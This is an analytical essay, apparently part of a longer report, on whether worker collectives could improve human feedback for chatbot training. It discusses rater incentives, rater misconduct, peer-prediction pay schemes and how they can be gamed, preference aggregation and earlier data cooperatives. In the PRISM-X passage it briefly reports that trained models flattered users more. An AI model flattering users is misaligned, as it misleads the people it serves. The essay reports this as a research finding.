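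Ho and colleagues also tried other tasks and concluded that bonuses help only where more effort produces a better result. A newer and larger experiment fits that explanation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, which a bonus cannot teach. The bonus was also a weak incentive, worth an average of only 7.5 pence per person because one participant in ten could win it.

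The form of a bonus also affects how much a buyer gains from checking more work. The theoretical part of *How Humans Help LLMs* models the buyer's loss from being unable to observe raters' effort directly. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, four times as many checks cut this loss to about a quarter. With a single bonus for passing a test, the same increase cuts it only to a little under half, because raters well above or far below the pass mark have little reason to try harder.

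These experiments lasted minutes, whereas a collective would raise pay for months. Shapiro and Stiglitz argued in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984) that people work harder when they earn more than they could elsewhere, because they have more to lose if caught slacking. A member who earns $37.50 an hour instead of $20 would lose $3,500 if the collective expelled her with 200 hours left on a project. If skimming the answers saved her effort worth $500, a one-in-seven chance of expulsion would be enough to deter her. The argument depends on the collective expelling people, and it also applies to any vendor that pays $37.50.

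### Instructions, training and time

In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), American data workers describe what they think lowers quality. The union published the report in September 2025 with its parent union, the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July.

Only 14% of respondents found the standards they had to meet completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Employers set an estimated time for each task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to review a video that could last three hours. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limit.

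Among respondents, 15% called their training highly effective and 36% called it not effective. The summary reports that 87% regularly receive tasks they are not adequately trained for, but this figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". A more useful figure is the 46% who said this happened several times a week or more.

The union tested the survey questions on its own members and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of anybody's work. Most respondents were employees of contracting firms, with a median wage of $15 an hour, and their problems may differ from those of the lawyers and physicists whom Mercor recruits. Still, raters can judge better than outsiders whether their instructions make sense. Several respondents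 described having work rejected without explanation, which gives a rater no way to improve.

Giving workers more time does not always improve their feedback. Lim and Huang (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, limited how long workers could look at each picture in an image-labelling task. The limit made less difference as they lengthened it, and combining several workers' answers preserved the quality of the data. Reading two long legal answers, however, takes much longer than recognising a dog in a picture. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but once they accounted for other differences between participants, those who spent longer were more accurate.

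A collective could use this evidence to bargain for paid training and a trial round in which members time the tasks. It could also pass on complaints about confusing instructions without revealing who complained. But the developer writes the criteria, and a collective that receives them only through a vendor can't clarify them for its members.

### Keeping experienced raters

The survey's respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year. Staying longer could improve quality because workers learn the instructions and buyers learn which workers to trust. A group that had worked for the same developer before might also need less time to settle in, so the developer would discard less of the group's early data.

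Research on unions offers indirect evidence that a collective would keep raters longer. Freeman and Medoff found in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that unionised American workers quit less often than similar non-union workers on the same pay. They thought this was because workers who can complain effectively have less need to leave. But those workers had continuing jobs. A rater whose project ends after six weeks has to leave, and a collective could keep her only by finding her another project.

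### Members who review one another

*Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016) modelled groups of crowd workers on medieval guilds, which certified their own members' skill. The researchers randomly assigned 300 Mechanical Turk workers to a guild or a comparison group for two weeks. In both groups, workers rated samples of each other's work without knowing whose it was. In the guild, the ratings raised or lowered workers' levels, which employers could see, and workers received the comments on their work. In the comparison group, the ratings had no consequences and workers did not receive the comments.

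The researchers then compared the ratings with workers' accuracy on tasks with known answers. The correlation was 0.36 in the guild and 0.18 in the comparison group, where it was not statistically significant. Mechanical Turk's own approval rate did not predict accuracy. Guild members were also stricter, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 4, compared with 3.0 in the comparison group.

A correlation of 0.36 means that ratings accounted for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. With groups of this size, the gap between 0.36 and 0.18 could be due to chance. The guild may also have improved people's work, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment is mainly evidence that peers can help identify good workers, and that buyers may learn more from peers than from a platform's score.

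Reviewing costs money. Whiting and colleagues suggest setting aside 10% of pay to review one task in ten. For a member on $37.50 an hour, that would be $3.75, three-quarters of the $5 that the collective deducts for all its costs. Reviewing also caused tension among members. Some suspected reviewers of being harsh to prove that they deserved their own level, and a few disliked having their reputation depend on colleagues at all.

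For preference data, reviewers would have to avoid marking raters down for unusual tastes. They could ask raters to give a short reason for some of their choices, and judge whether the reason showed that the rater had read both answers. Reviewers who judged a choice by whether they would have made it themselves would run into the same problems as measuring agreement.

### Raters who pass off AI output as their own

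A rater can paste a task into a chatbot and submit the reply. The developer then pays human wages for AI feedback it could have produced itself for almost nothing.

Early estimates of AI use by crowd workers came from tasks that suited chatbots. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, which is a serious problem for a developer paying for variety.

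Newer work finds that suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, in five groups of about 50. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific (four people) and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm who had used a chatbot. When they asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the difference between four people and none is too small to prove that the request worked. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

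Both platforms paid $1.25 for the same five-minute survey, so pay cannot explain the difference. It may come from how each platform recruits and screens people, or from who chooses to work there. Neither platform is a cooperative, so a company can have a fairly honest workforce without giving workers ownership.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem outside that experiment. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated ones. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work. Neither proves that a worker used AI, but 17 of the 44 rejected the submissions and the same number blocked workers. Some of those workers had probably done nothing wrong. A collective could give accused members a hearing, and members might more readily accept having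 their typing recorded if a committee they elected held the records.

Chatbot use is harder to detect in comparisons than in written answers because a click contains no writing to examine. A rater could ask a chatbot which answer is better and select it without pasting anything. Showing the same pair twice would not help much if the chatbot chose the same answer both times, and a good chatbot would pass most hidden test questions. Higher pay doesn't remove the temptation, since raters who ask a chatbot earn as much as those who read both answers. If a collective has an advantage, it is that members know that AI feedback is their main competitor and that they could all lose the contract if a fraud were exposed.

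### A stake in the result

That shared interest may be too weak to change how any one member behaves, since each member of a large collective receives only a small share of any extra income. In the CrowdCO-OP experiment, pooling pay reduced cheating but had no significant effect on accuracy.

People may take more care when the subject matters to them. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) held workshops for activists, journalists and researchers concerned with the killing of women because of their gender. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries judged how news articles reported such killings. Participants in the later workshops received $60, or $100 if they also led a discussion group. Afterwards, 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, for between $40 and $190.

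The researchers brought a draft list of good and bad reporting practices and let participants change it. Participants added a bad practice common in Spanish-language coverage, using the passive voice to excuse the killer. They also noticed that the English example "passionate outburst" had been translated as *crimen pasional*, a loaded term long used in Spanish to excuse such murders. A vendor's worker with five minutes per article would have had little chance to point this out.

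Some disagreements remained. Participants differed over whether an article should give the exact location of a crime, partly because the rules differ between countries. Gao and colleagues moved to separate workshops in Spanish and English and aimed for "tactical consensus", their term for an agreement good enough to work with. Their account shows how raters can improve the criteria, but not whether the finished labels were more accurate than a vendor's. Their method also suits writing rubrics better than making 60,000 quick comparisons. People who care about a subject may also have reasons to push the model towards their own view, which the next section considers.

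### Paying for informative answers

When nobody knows the right answer, a buyer can base pay on how one rater's answer compares with another's. Economists call this peer prediction, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out an early version in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It is hard to reward honesty this way without also rewarding raters for guessing the majority view.

Suppose raters mark answers "good" or "bad" and earn $1 each time their mark matches another rater's. In the past, 80% of marks were "good". A rater who dislikes an answer thinks there is a 40% chance that another rater will also mark it "bad", twice the usual 20%, because other people may notice the same flaw. She expects to earn 40 cents for marking it "bad" and 60 cents for marking it "good", so she hides her opinion.

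The Peer Truth Serum pays raters more for matching another rater on an unusual rating. It divides $1 by the rating's usual frequency, so a match on "good" pays $1/0.8, or $1.25, and a match on "bad" pays $1/0.2, or $5. A rater who likes a response expects another rater to agree 85% of the time.

| What the rater really thinks | Expected pay for marking "good" | Expected pay for marking "bad" |
|---|---|---|
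| The answer is good | $1.06 | $0.75 |
| The answer is bad | $0.75 | $2.00 |

Honesty now pays better in both cases. An honest rater earns an average of $1.25 per answer, while a rater who marks answers without reading them earns $1.00. The method therefore pays 25 cents per answer for the effort of reading, and it will fail if raters value that effort at more than 25 cents.

Members who coordinate can defeat a payment scheme that rewards matching marks and pays more for rarer ones. If they all mark everything "bad", each earns $5 per answer. The buyer can recalculate how common each mark is from the new data, which cuts the payment for "bad" to $1 because everyone now uses it. But members could instead agree to mark an answer "bad" only when it has an odd number of words. If half the answers do, each mark is 50% common and each match pays $2. Members always match, so they earn 60% more than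 honest raters, but their marks show only whether each answer has an odd or even number of words.

The developer's best defence is to compare members only with raters outside the collective. Those raters don't follow the secret rule, so a member who uses it earns $1.00 again and would earn more by rating honestly. But a collective has the most bargaining power when it includes nearly everyone with the right skill, which leaves few outsiders for comparison. The developer would then have to rely on hidden questions or its own experts.

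Peer prediction can also pay raters more for hiding an honest minority view. A fluent Welsh speaker may notice that an answer in Welsh is rude but know that most raters with weaker Welsh will miss it. If she expects only 15% of them to agree with her, she can expect to earn 75 cents for rating the answer "bad" and $1.06 for rating it "good". To avoid this, the buyer would have to compare her ratings with those of other fluent speakers.

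*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016) provides thin experimental support. The researchers described bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers in plain English. In their preliminary results, wording inspired by the Peer Truth Serum improved performance on difficult emotion-labelling tasks but not on easy ones.

### Could a vendor do as well?

One reason for scepticism is that a collective may protect its weakest raters. If 600 of 1,000 raters expect to fail a stricter test, they can vote it down, whereas a vendor can introduce it without a vote. Elected stewards also have reason to avoid expelling people who vote for them. The strict reviews in *Crowd Guilds* are only weak evidence against this, because the reviewers did not know whose work they were rating and their guild lasted two weeks. A collective could reduce the risk by keeping reviews anonymous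 and having an outside examiner set the pass mark.

It is unclear whether ownership itself affects the quality of feedback. Ho, Beck, Whiting and their colleagues tested pay and review, but not ownership. Any vendor can raise pay, train workers properly, allow more time and introduce peer review without changing who owns the company, and a developer that wants better feedback could require these conditions in its next contract.

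Whether vendors will spend more on training depends on whether developers can recognise good work. If they can't, a vendor that does so has higher costs and gains nothing in return. A collective faces the same problem, but its members have their own reasons to want paid training and reasonable time limits. They would probably ask for both even if the data did not improve, in which case the developer would pay more for the same quality.

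A fair test would give a collective and a vendor the same tasks, instructions and pay. *Quality Assured* (2024), a study of image labelling, offers a useful design. It gave work to 216 annotators and 34 quality checkers at four companies, and to 708 workers on Mechanical Turk, using three increasingly detailed sets of instructions at least ten days apart. The study did not include a cooperative, but a developer could add one to a similar trial and give both groups hidden questions and repeated pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 83% and 87% accuracy, the trial would need about 1,250 answers to hidden questions from each group, and more if each rater answered several.

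## Whose preferences a collective represents

Even careful and honest ratings record only the preferences of the people who gave them. A chatbot may have millions of users who never rated anything, so a collective that supplies feedback for it affects many people who are not members.

A group represents a population statistically if its members resemble that population closely enough for their answers to predict the population's. It represents people politically if they authorised it to speak for them, for example by joining it and electing its stewards. A pollster's sample of 1,000 adults may resemble the whole country, but nobody in it can agree to anything on the country's behalf. A union of 1,000 raters in Nairobi can sign a contract for its members, but the chatbot answers they prefer may be a poor guide to what users in Osaka would prefer.

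Developers seldom make clear whom they want raters to represent, if anyone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide, providing evidence about facts or a community's preferences, and having the authority to decide how the model should behave. OpenAI gave raters the first role when it trained InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They preferred raters who agreed with them, so it hardly mattered whether those raters resembled the public.

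To provide evidence of a community's preferences, raters must be statistically representative of it. Authority to make decisions is harder to obtain. Coyne thinks raters can have that authority if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A collective's authority comes from its members' consent, so it extends only to them.

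### Who joins, and what weighting can repair

Few collectives would happen to be representative of the public. People might join because a colleague did, because they have time for the work or because they are angry with their vendor.

Suppose 800 of a collective's 1,000 members live in cities and 200 in the countryside, while the chatbot's users are half urban and half rural. To correct for this difference, the developer weights each member by their group's share of the users divided by its share of the members. Each city member gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each rural member 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 70% of the city members and 40% of the rural members prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, weighting lowers the overall share who prefer the blunt answer from 64% to 55%.

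Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now leans heavily on 200 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The 1,000 members therefore provide about as much information as a balanced sample of 640 people, and the standard error rises from about 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. If only 20 members were rural, each of them would count as 25 people and the effective sample size would be 78.

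Weights cannot correct for differences between joiners and non-joiners within the same group. Suppose only 25% of rural non-members prefer the blunt answer. Nearly all rural users are non-members, so about 47.5% of all users prefer the blunt answer and most prefer the gentle one. The weighted estimate for the blunt answer is still 55%. Recruiting another 1,000 members in the same way would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

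Worker collectives may be especially prone to selection bias, since people's reasons for joining could affect their ratings. Someone who joins a raters' union may judge a chatbot's advice about strikes differently from a colleague of the same age and sex, in the same town, who hasn't joined.

The developer can weight the data to balance it, but a cooperative cannot multiply rural members' votes by 2.5 without giving up the rule of one member, one vote. The cooperative could therefore deliver balanced data under contracts that its city members chose.

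### Feedback from deliberately varied groups

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Participants talked to 21 chatbots, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", producing 68,371 scores. The British and American samples, about 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone had to speak English, and the group as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

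The researchers then simulated panels that each picked one chatbot for everybody. Compared with representative panels of 100 Americans, panels of 100 white Americans tended to pick chatbots that the whole population rated higher on average but non-white people rated lower. In contests with up to three others, even the most popular chatbot was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

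Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic compiled the widely supported principles into a written "constitution" and trained a model using AI feedback based on it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on language and maths tests. Coyne sees this method as a mixture of authority and evidence, because an outside body chooses the principles. The participants had no organisation that could hold Anthropic to the result.

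A varied group's feedback is of limited use if all the answers it judges are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that reflected different values, and the researchers compared these choices with answers from 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned so consistently towards secular values and self-expression that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time.

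Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised that figure to 60%. In training tests with PRISM's prompts, models barely learned any of the values from ordinary answers, but models trained on the more varied answers beat their original versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge made the choices in these tests, so the results show that models can learn such preferences but don't show that users were happier.

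Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. They hired the raters through a data labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. A collective could bargain over which answers its members see, since whoever writes the answers decides which preferences members can express. It could also ask for a "neither" button, because Yeh and colleagues found that raters without one had to choose arbitrarily when both answers were harmful or misleading.

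For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned in September 2025 to try models trained on the group's earlier ratings. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback 4.3 points higher than the generic model it was based on. Also adapting the model to each person's own past ratings added only another 1.5 points.

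Part of the improvement came from longer answers. The trained models also flattered users more and behaved more like friends. The experiment did not include a model trained on feedback from an equally large but less diverse group, so it cannot separate the benefit of diverse feedback from that of more feedback.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used no raters to produce its training data. Instead, language models turned the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries had given to a long-running survey of values into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. In the five countries tested, models trained on one country's data moved 16–28% closer to that country's cultural profile. In blind tests in India, Brazil and Japan, people picked the trained model's answer as more typical of their country about 66% of the time. But the trained models remained much more alike than the countries,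 keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries.

PLURAL shows that people can be well represented statistically without being represented politically. The survey respondents had authorised nobody to speak for them to an AI developer. Agarwal and colleagues also kept answers that justified bribery or gave men a greater right to jobs, and left others to decide how to handle those answers. Members of a collective could at least debate that decision, which a survey gives respondents no way to make.

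### How an average loses a minority

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows a hidden rule for combining preferences, rather than society's preferences. The rule would matter even if the raters were perfectly representative.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that offers comfort from their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose there is also a third reply, which first asks whether the user finds comfort in faith, and 1,000 members of a collective score each reply out of ten.

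| Reply | Rating by 800 members | Rating by 200 members | Average over members | Average if both groups count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Religious | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Asks first | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A reward model that learns the members' average ratings gives the secular reply the highest score. Training then pushes the chatbot to give that reply to all users rather than to 80% of them. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the other replies may not disappear completely, but the 200 members will mostly get the secular reply, which they rated 2.

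If the two groups have equal weight, the compromise reply, which asks first, wins. But somebody has to decide that these are the groups that matter, rather than young and old or rich and poor. Members also need to rate the replies. If they only compare pairs and always pick the reply they prefer, every weighted comparison splits 50–50 and the reward model scores all three replies the same. The data would not show that both groups could accept the compromise.

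A related method, MaxMin-RLHF, favours the answer that is best for the least satisfied group. In this case, that is also the reply that asks first. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

Training a separate reward model for each group could give every group a reply it rates 9. But the chatbot would have to know which group a user belongs to, and guessing from a name or country risks stereotyping. The evidence for large gains is also weak so far. Individual tuning added little in PRISM-X, perhaps because most participants had given only a few ratings. Separate training for each country preserved less than a fifth of the differences in PLURAL.

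**Negotiated rules.** The collective and the developer could agree that the chatbot will not bring up religion unless the user does. Such a rule covers situations nobody has rated, and outsiders can read it and object. But getting the rule depends on bargaining power, and the 800 members can outvote the 200 when the collective decides what to ask for. "Jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues (2022) that Coyne discusses, could protect the smaller group. The developer models each rater separately and chooses which mix of people decides an answer. A contract could reserve half the seats on these simulated juries for the 200.

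No method of combining preferences will satisfy everyone. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once. A collective can still choose its rule openly, while pooling preferences in a reward model applies a rule without a vote.

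Quality control can also change whose preferences count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no real preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make one up on the spot. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filter may well improve the data, but if inconsistent raters are more common in one group, perhaps because they are working in a second language, it also removes more of that group's votes. A collective should therefore want to see who fails the checks as well as how many people do.

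### Exaggerating to move the model

Ratings can reveal a compromise, but people can gain by exaggerating their views. In the example above, where both groups count equally, the 800 members could rate the secular reply 10 and the other two 1. The secular reply would then average 6, the religious one 5 and the compromise 4. If the 200 did the same for the religious reply, the secular and religious replies would tie at 5.5 and the compromise would fall to 1, even though everyone's honest rating of it was 7.

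*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rater can change the outcome in her favor by misreporting her preferences. In a version of the paper's example, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and zero on warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. Her real satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater's falls from 1/2 to zero.

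Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they only choose between two answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the reward model responds to how strongly raters appear to prefer an answer, because stronger preferences produce more one-sided choices. Suppose 800 raters are indifferent between blunt and gentle answers, while 200 slightly prefer gentle ones and would honestly choose them in 60% of similar pairs. Gentle answers then win 52% of all comparisons. If the 200 choose gentle answers every time, that share rises to 60%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two kinds of answer grows from 0.08 to 0.41.

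A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. Their proof relies on a classic result about voting. When there are more than two options, a rule that nobody can manipulate must in essence either let one voter decide or ignore all but two of the options. Results with ordinary feedback may be much better than this worst case.

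Their partial remedy is to estimate how much each rater values each quality, then use the median of those estimates instead of the average. The most a rater could still gain by lying shrinks as raters supply more comparisons, roughly halving when they supply four times as many. This assumes the model can adjust each quality independently, which is doubtful when, for example, a shorter answer leaves less room for explanation.

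Using the median can also leave a minority with no influence. Suppose 600 raters want a caution level of 4 out of 10 and 400 want 8. The average is 5.6, and the 400 could raise it to 6.4 by all claiming to want 10. The median is 4 whatever the 400 claim, which prevents them from gaining by exaggerating but also means their honest opinion has no effect. A collective that wants to protect its smaller groups may therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation.

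### Does organising make manipulation easier?

A rater acting alone can barely change the result, but a collective can coordinate 200 people. It may also have won the right to know who the buyer is, what the model is for and how the developer combines the ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how their ratings are combined. The information that members need to hold a steward accountable would therefore also help members who want to steer the model.

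Coordination is easier to detect than a private lie, because somebody has to tell 200 people what to do, and one of them may reveal the instruction. The developer could also look for a sudden change in ratings after a members' meeting, or compare members' ratings with those of outside raters. The ratings alone are weak evidence of coordination, because rural members who sincerely dislike blunt answers would make the same one-sided choices as members following an instruction.

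Organising probably makes it easier for members to manipulate the model through their ratings, and makes the manipulation easier to discover only if somebody leaks the plan. The better defence is to give members an open way to influence the model. They could vote on the rules they want the developer to adopt, publish the result and argue for it in negotiations, while still rating answers individually. The contract could forbid stewards from telling members which answers to prefer, and let the developer cancel if they do. Vendors should face the same ban, since they also send instructions to thousands of raters at once.

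### A membership or a paid sample

To find out what a population prefers, a developer would normally do better with a paid sample. The developer can choose whom to invite and set quotas for each group, without first building an organisation. Participants in PRISM earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, so paying all 1,500 of them cost roughly £16,000. The results can also last, since 92% of those who returned for PRISM-X two years later said their original description of how a chatbot should behave still reflected their views. That weakens the case for a permanent body whose only purpose is to measure general preferences.

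Most samples drawn from online panels are not random. People who join a panel may differ from others in the same group, just as a collective's members do. Panels also have few members in some countries. Agarwal and colleagues had to leave Malaysia and Zimbabwe out of their human tests because Prolific had too few participants there. Collectives built around a language or an indigenous community may reach people whom panels miss.

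A membership is better suited than a sample to decisions that need somebody's consent. Unlike people who are only sampled, members can act through their stewards to refuse a contract, demand an audit or check a year later whether the developer kept its promises, at least on matters of their pay and the use of their ratings. Members' claim to shape the model itself is strongest when they are also the people it affects, as when Welsh-speaking nurses rate medical advice in Welsh.

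Coyne recommends different ways of settling different questions. The developer can set a chatbot's tone itself, and people with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medicine's dose is correct. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, which a good sample can estimate. People with authority to decide for the public should settle whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. A raters' union has no such authority, however democratic it is internally. A randomly selected assembly has a better claim if the developer commits in advance to following its decision, though many people would trust only a body they had elected.

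A developer could also buy most of its ratings from a collective and check them against a small outside sample. In the example of blunt and gentle answers, the collective's weighted figure was 55% and the true share was 47.5%. A random sample of 400 users would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, small enough to detect this 7.5-point gap more often than not. If the gap appeared, the collective would know which people it had failed to recruit, and the developer would have a reason to help pay to recruit them.

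## What happened to earlier data cooperatives and data trusts

Since about 2015, people have founded cooperatives to pool health records and data from gig work, and researchers have run pilots of data trusts. None of these projects sold human feedback, and most of the data they pooled already existed. But they faced problems that a feedback collective would also face, such as persuading people to join, finding someone to pay them and getting members to take part in decisions.

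### Health records in Zurich, Barcelona and Liverpool

Researchers at ETH Zürich and the Bern University of Applied Sciences founded MIDATA, a non-profit cooperative in Zurich, in 2015. People in Switzerland can open an account and store copies of their medical records or data from a health app. When a research team asks to use the data, an ethics committee reviews the project, and each account holder then decides whether to release their data. Research teams pay the cooperative rather than the account holders, and it spends the money on its own aims.

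MIDATA account holders don't have to join the cooperative, but those who do can vote at its general assembly. The membership fee was 40 Swiss francs in the cooperative's early years. According to MIDATA's *Become a member*, the assembly decides on the articles of association, the board and the auditors, among other things.

By July 2018, 8,100 people had registered for an app that recorded pollen allergy symptoms and stored them in MIDATA accounts. Because the app asked users to open an account first, this number is better evidence of interest in pollen research than of interest in running a cooperative.

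MIDATA still exists. The Swiss company listing *MIDATA Genossenschaft* on onlineinfo.ch showed it as active in June 2026, and MIDATA still invites people to join on its website. But a cooperative can stay registered for years while doing very little, so this is weak evidence of how much research MIDATA supports.

Salus Coop applied a similar idea in Barcelona. It grew out of *SALUS.COOP* (2016), a study by Ideas for Change, supported by the Mobile World Capital Barcelona Foundation. Between July and December 2016, the project explored whether citizens would form a cooperative to govern the use of their health data, focusing on breast cancer. Data Collaboratives' *Salus Coop* describes a platform where individuals store their health data and control who uses it.

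Slides by Salus Coop, apparently from May 2024, put its membership at 46 people. The number appears beside the founding year, 2017, so it may refer only to the founders. Records from 46 people would be far too few for most medical research. It is unclear whether Salus now supplies data to any research team.

For *Still unproven*, a study presented in July 2024, Tempini and Doughty interviewed managers at Salus and at the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative, a health data project in north-west England. The interviews confirmed that running research through a cooperative creates its own day-to-day difficulties. The managers had no specific strategies for these, partly because other problems seemed more urgent. Tempini and Doughty called health data cooperatives "still largely an unproven model". They had found no earlier independent research on how the leading cooperatives worked in practice,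 although the first ones had appeared more than ten years before.

The Liverpool cooperative had public support. In 2020, the regional authority announced plans for £5.3 million of funding for health projects that use data. The cooperative was still not active a year later, according to *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a study for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

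### Drivers who pooled their trip records

Driver's Seat Cooperative is the closest of these cases to a collective of raters, since its members were gig workers who depended on a few large platforms. It began in Colorado in 2019 with an app that collected data from drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft and showed them how to earn more. The cooperative sold aggregated data to local governments and transport agencies. According to GPAI, these sales were the cooperative's only revenue in 2021.

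Driver's Seat also had charitable backing from the Rockefeller Foundation and won an award from a fund for prototypes, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*. The plan to sell data to local and state government appears in *Driver's Seat*, a profile by DRK Foundation, another backer.

Mozilla Foundation's profile also describes the cooperative's main handicap, which was that the platforms held most of the data. A driver can record her own trips and pay but cannot see how Uber divides work among the city's other drivers. Uber already had that information, while the cooperative had to collect it one driver at a time.

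Members of Driver's Seat elected representatives to a board that controlled the pooled data and approved every sale. GPAI suggests this spared drivers from judging each deal themselves. The arrangement also meant that the only option for a driver who objected to a sale was to leave the pool.

The cooperative's current status is unclear. Its Platform Co-op Directory entry, last updated in March 2024, lists its phase as "Reflection and introspection" and its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry describes the app's aims in the past tense but does not record a closure. It lists ten members and ten workers, so the membership figure may refer to staff rather than drivers.

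### LunaDNA: shares without votes

LunaDNA, a genetic database in San Diego, gave people shares in exchange for their data. When it opened in 2018, Williams called it a "co-op" in *Co-op Lets Users Barter DNA and Health Information for Shares*, but it was a limited liability company.

LunaDNA's *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2021), which the company had to file with the US financial regulator, lists how many shares members received for their data. A whole genome earned 300 shares, which the company valued at $21, and the results of a more basic DNA test earned 50 shares, or $3.50. Members also received one share, worth seven cents, for every five minutes a survey took, or 84 cents an hour. They could not sell these shares. The survey answers are the closest thing to human feedback that the four projects collected, because people produce them when asked.

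A separate company, LunaPBC, managed LunaDNA and made all the important decisions. LunaPBC had its own investors and raised $4.6 million from them in one funding round, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *LunaPBC Raises $4.6M for SEC-Recognized Community-Owned Genomic Health Data Platform*.

| | MIDATA | Driver's Seat | LunaDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people in charge | Members, with one vote each | Members elect representatives; workers hold at least 51% of board seats | The owners of LunaPBC |
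| Who approves a use of the data | An ethics committee, then each account holder | The board | LunaPBC, within the consent that members gave |
| Who receives a surplus | Nobody; the cooperative spends it on its aims | Members receive at least 51% of profits | Members, if LunaPBC decides to pay it out |
| What one person can do alone | Decline any project | Withdraw consent and ask for deletion | Withdraw their data and lose their shares |

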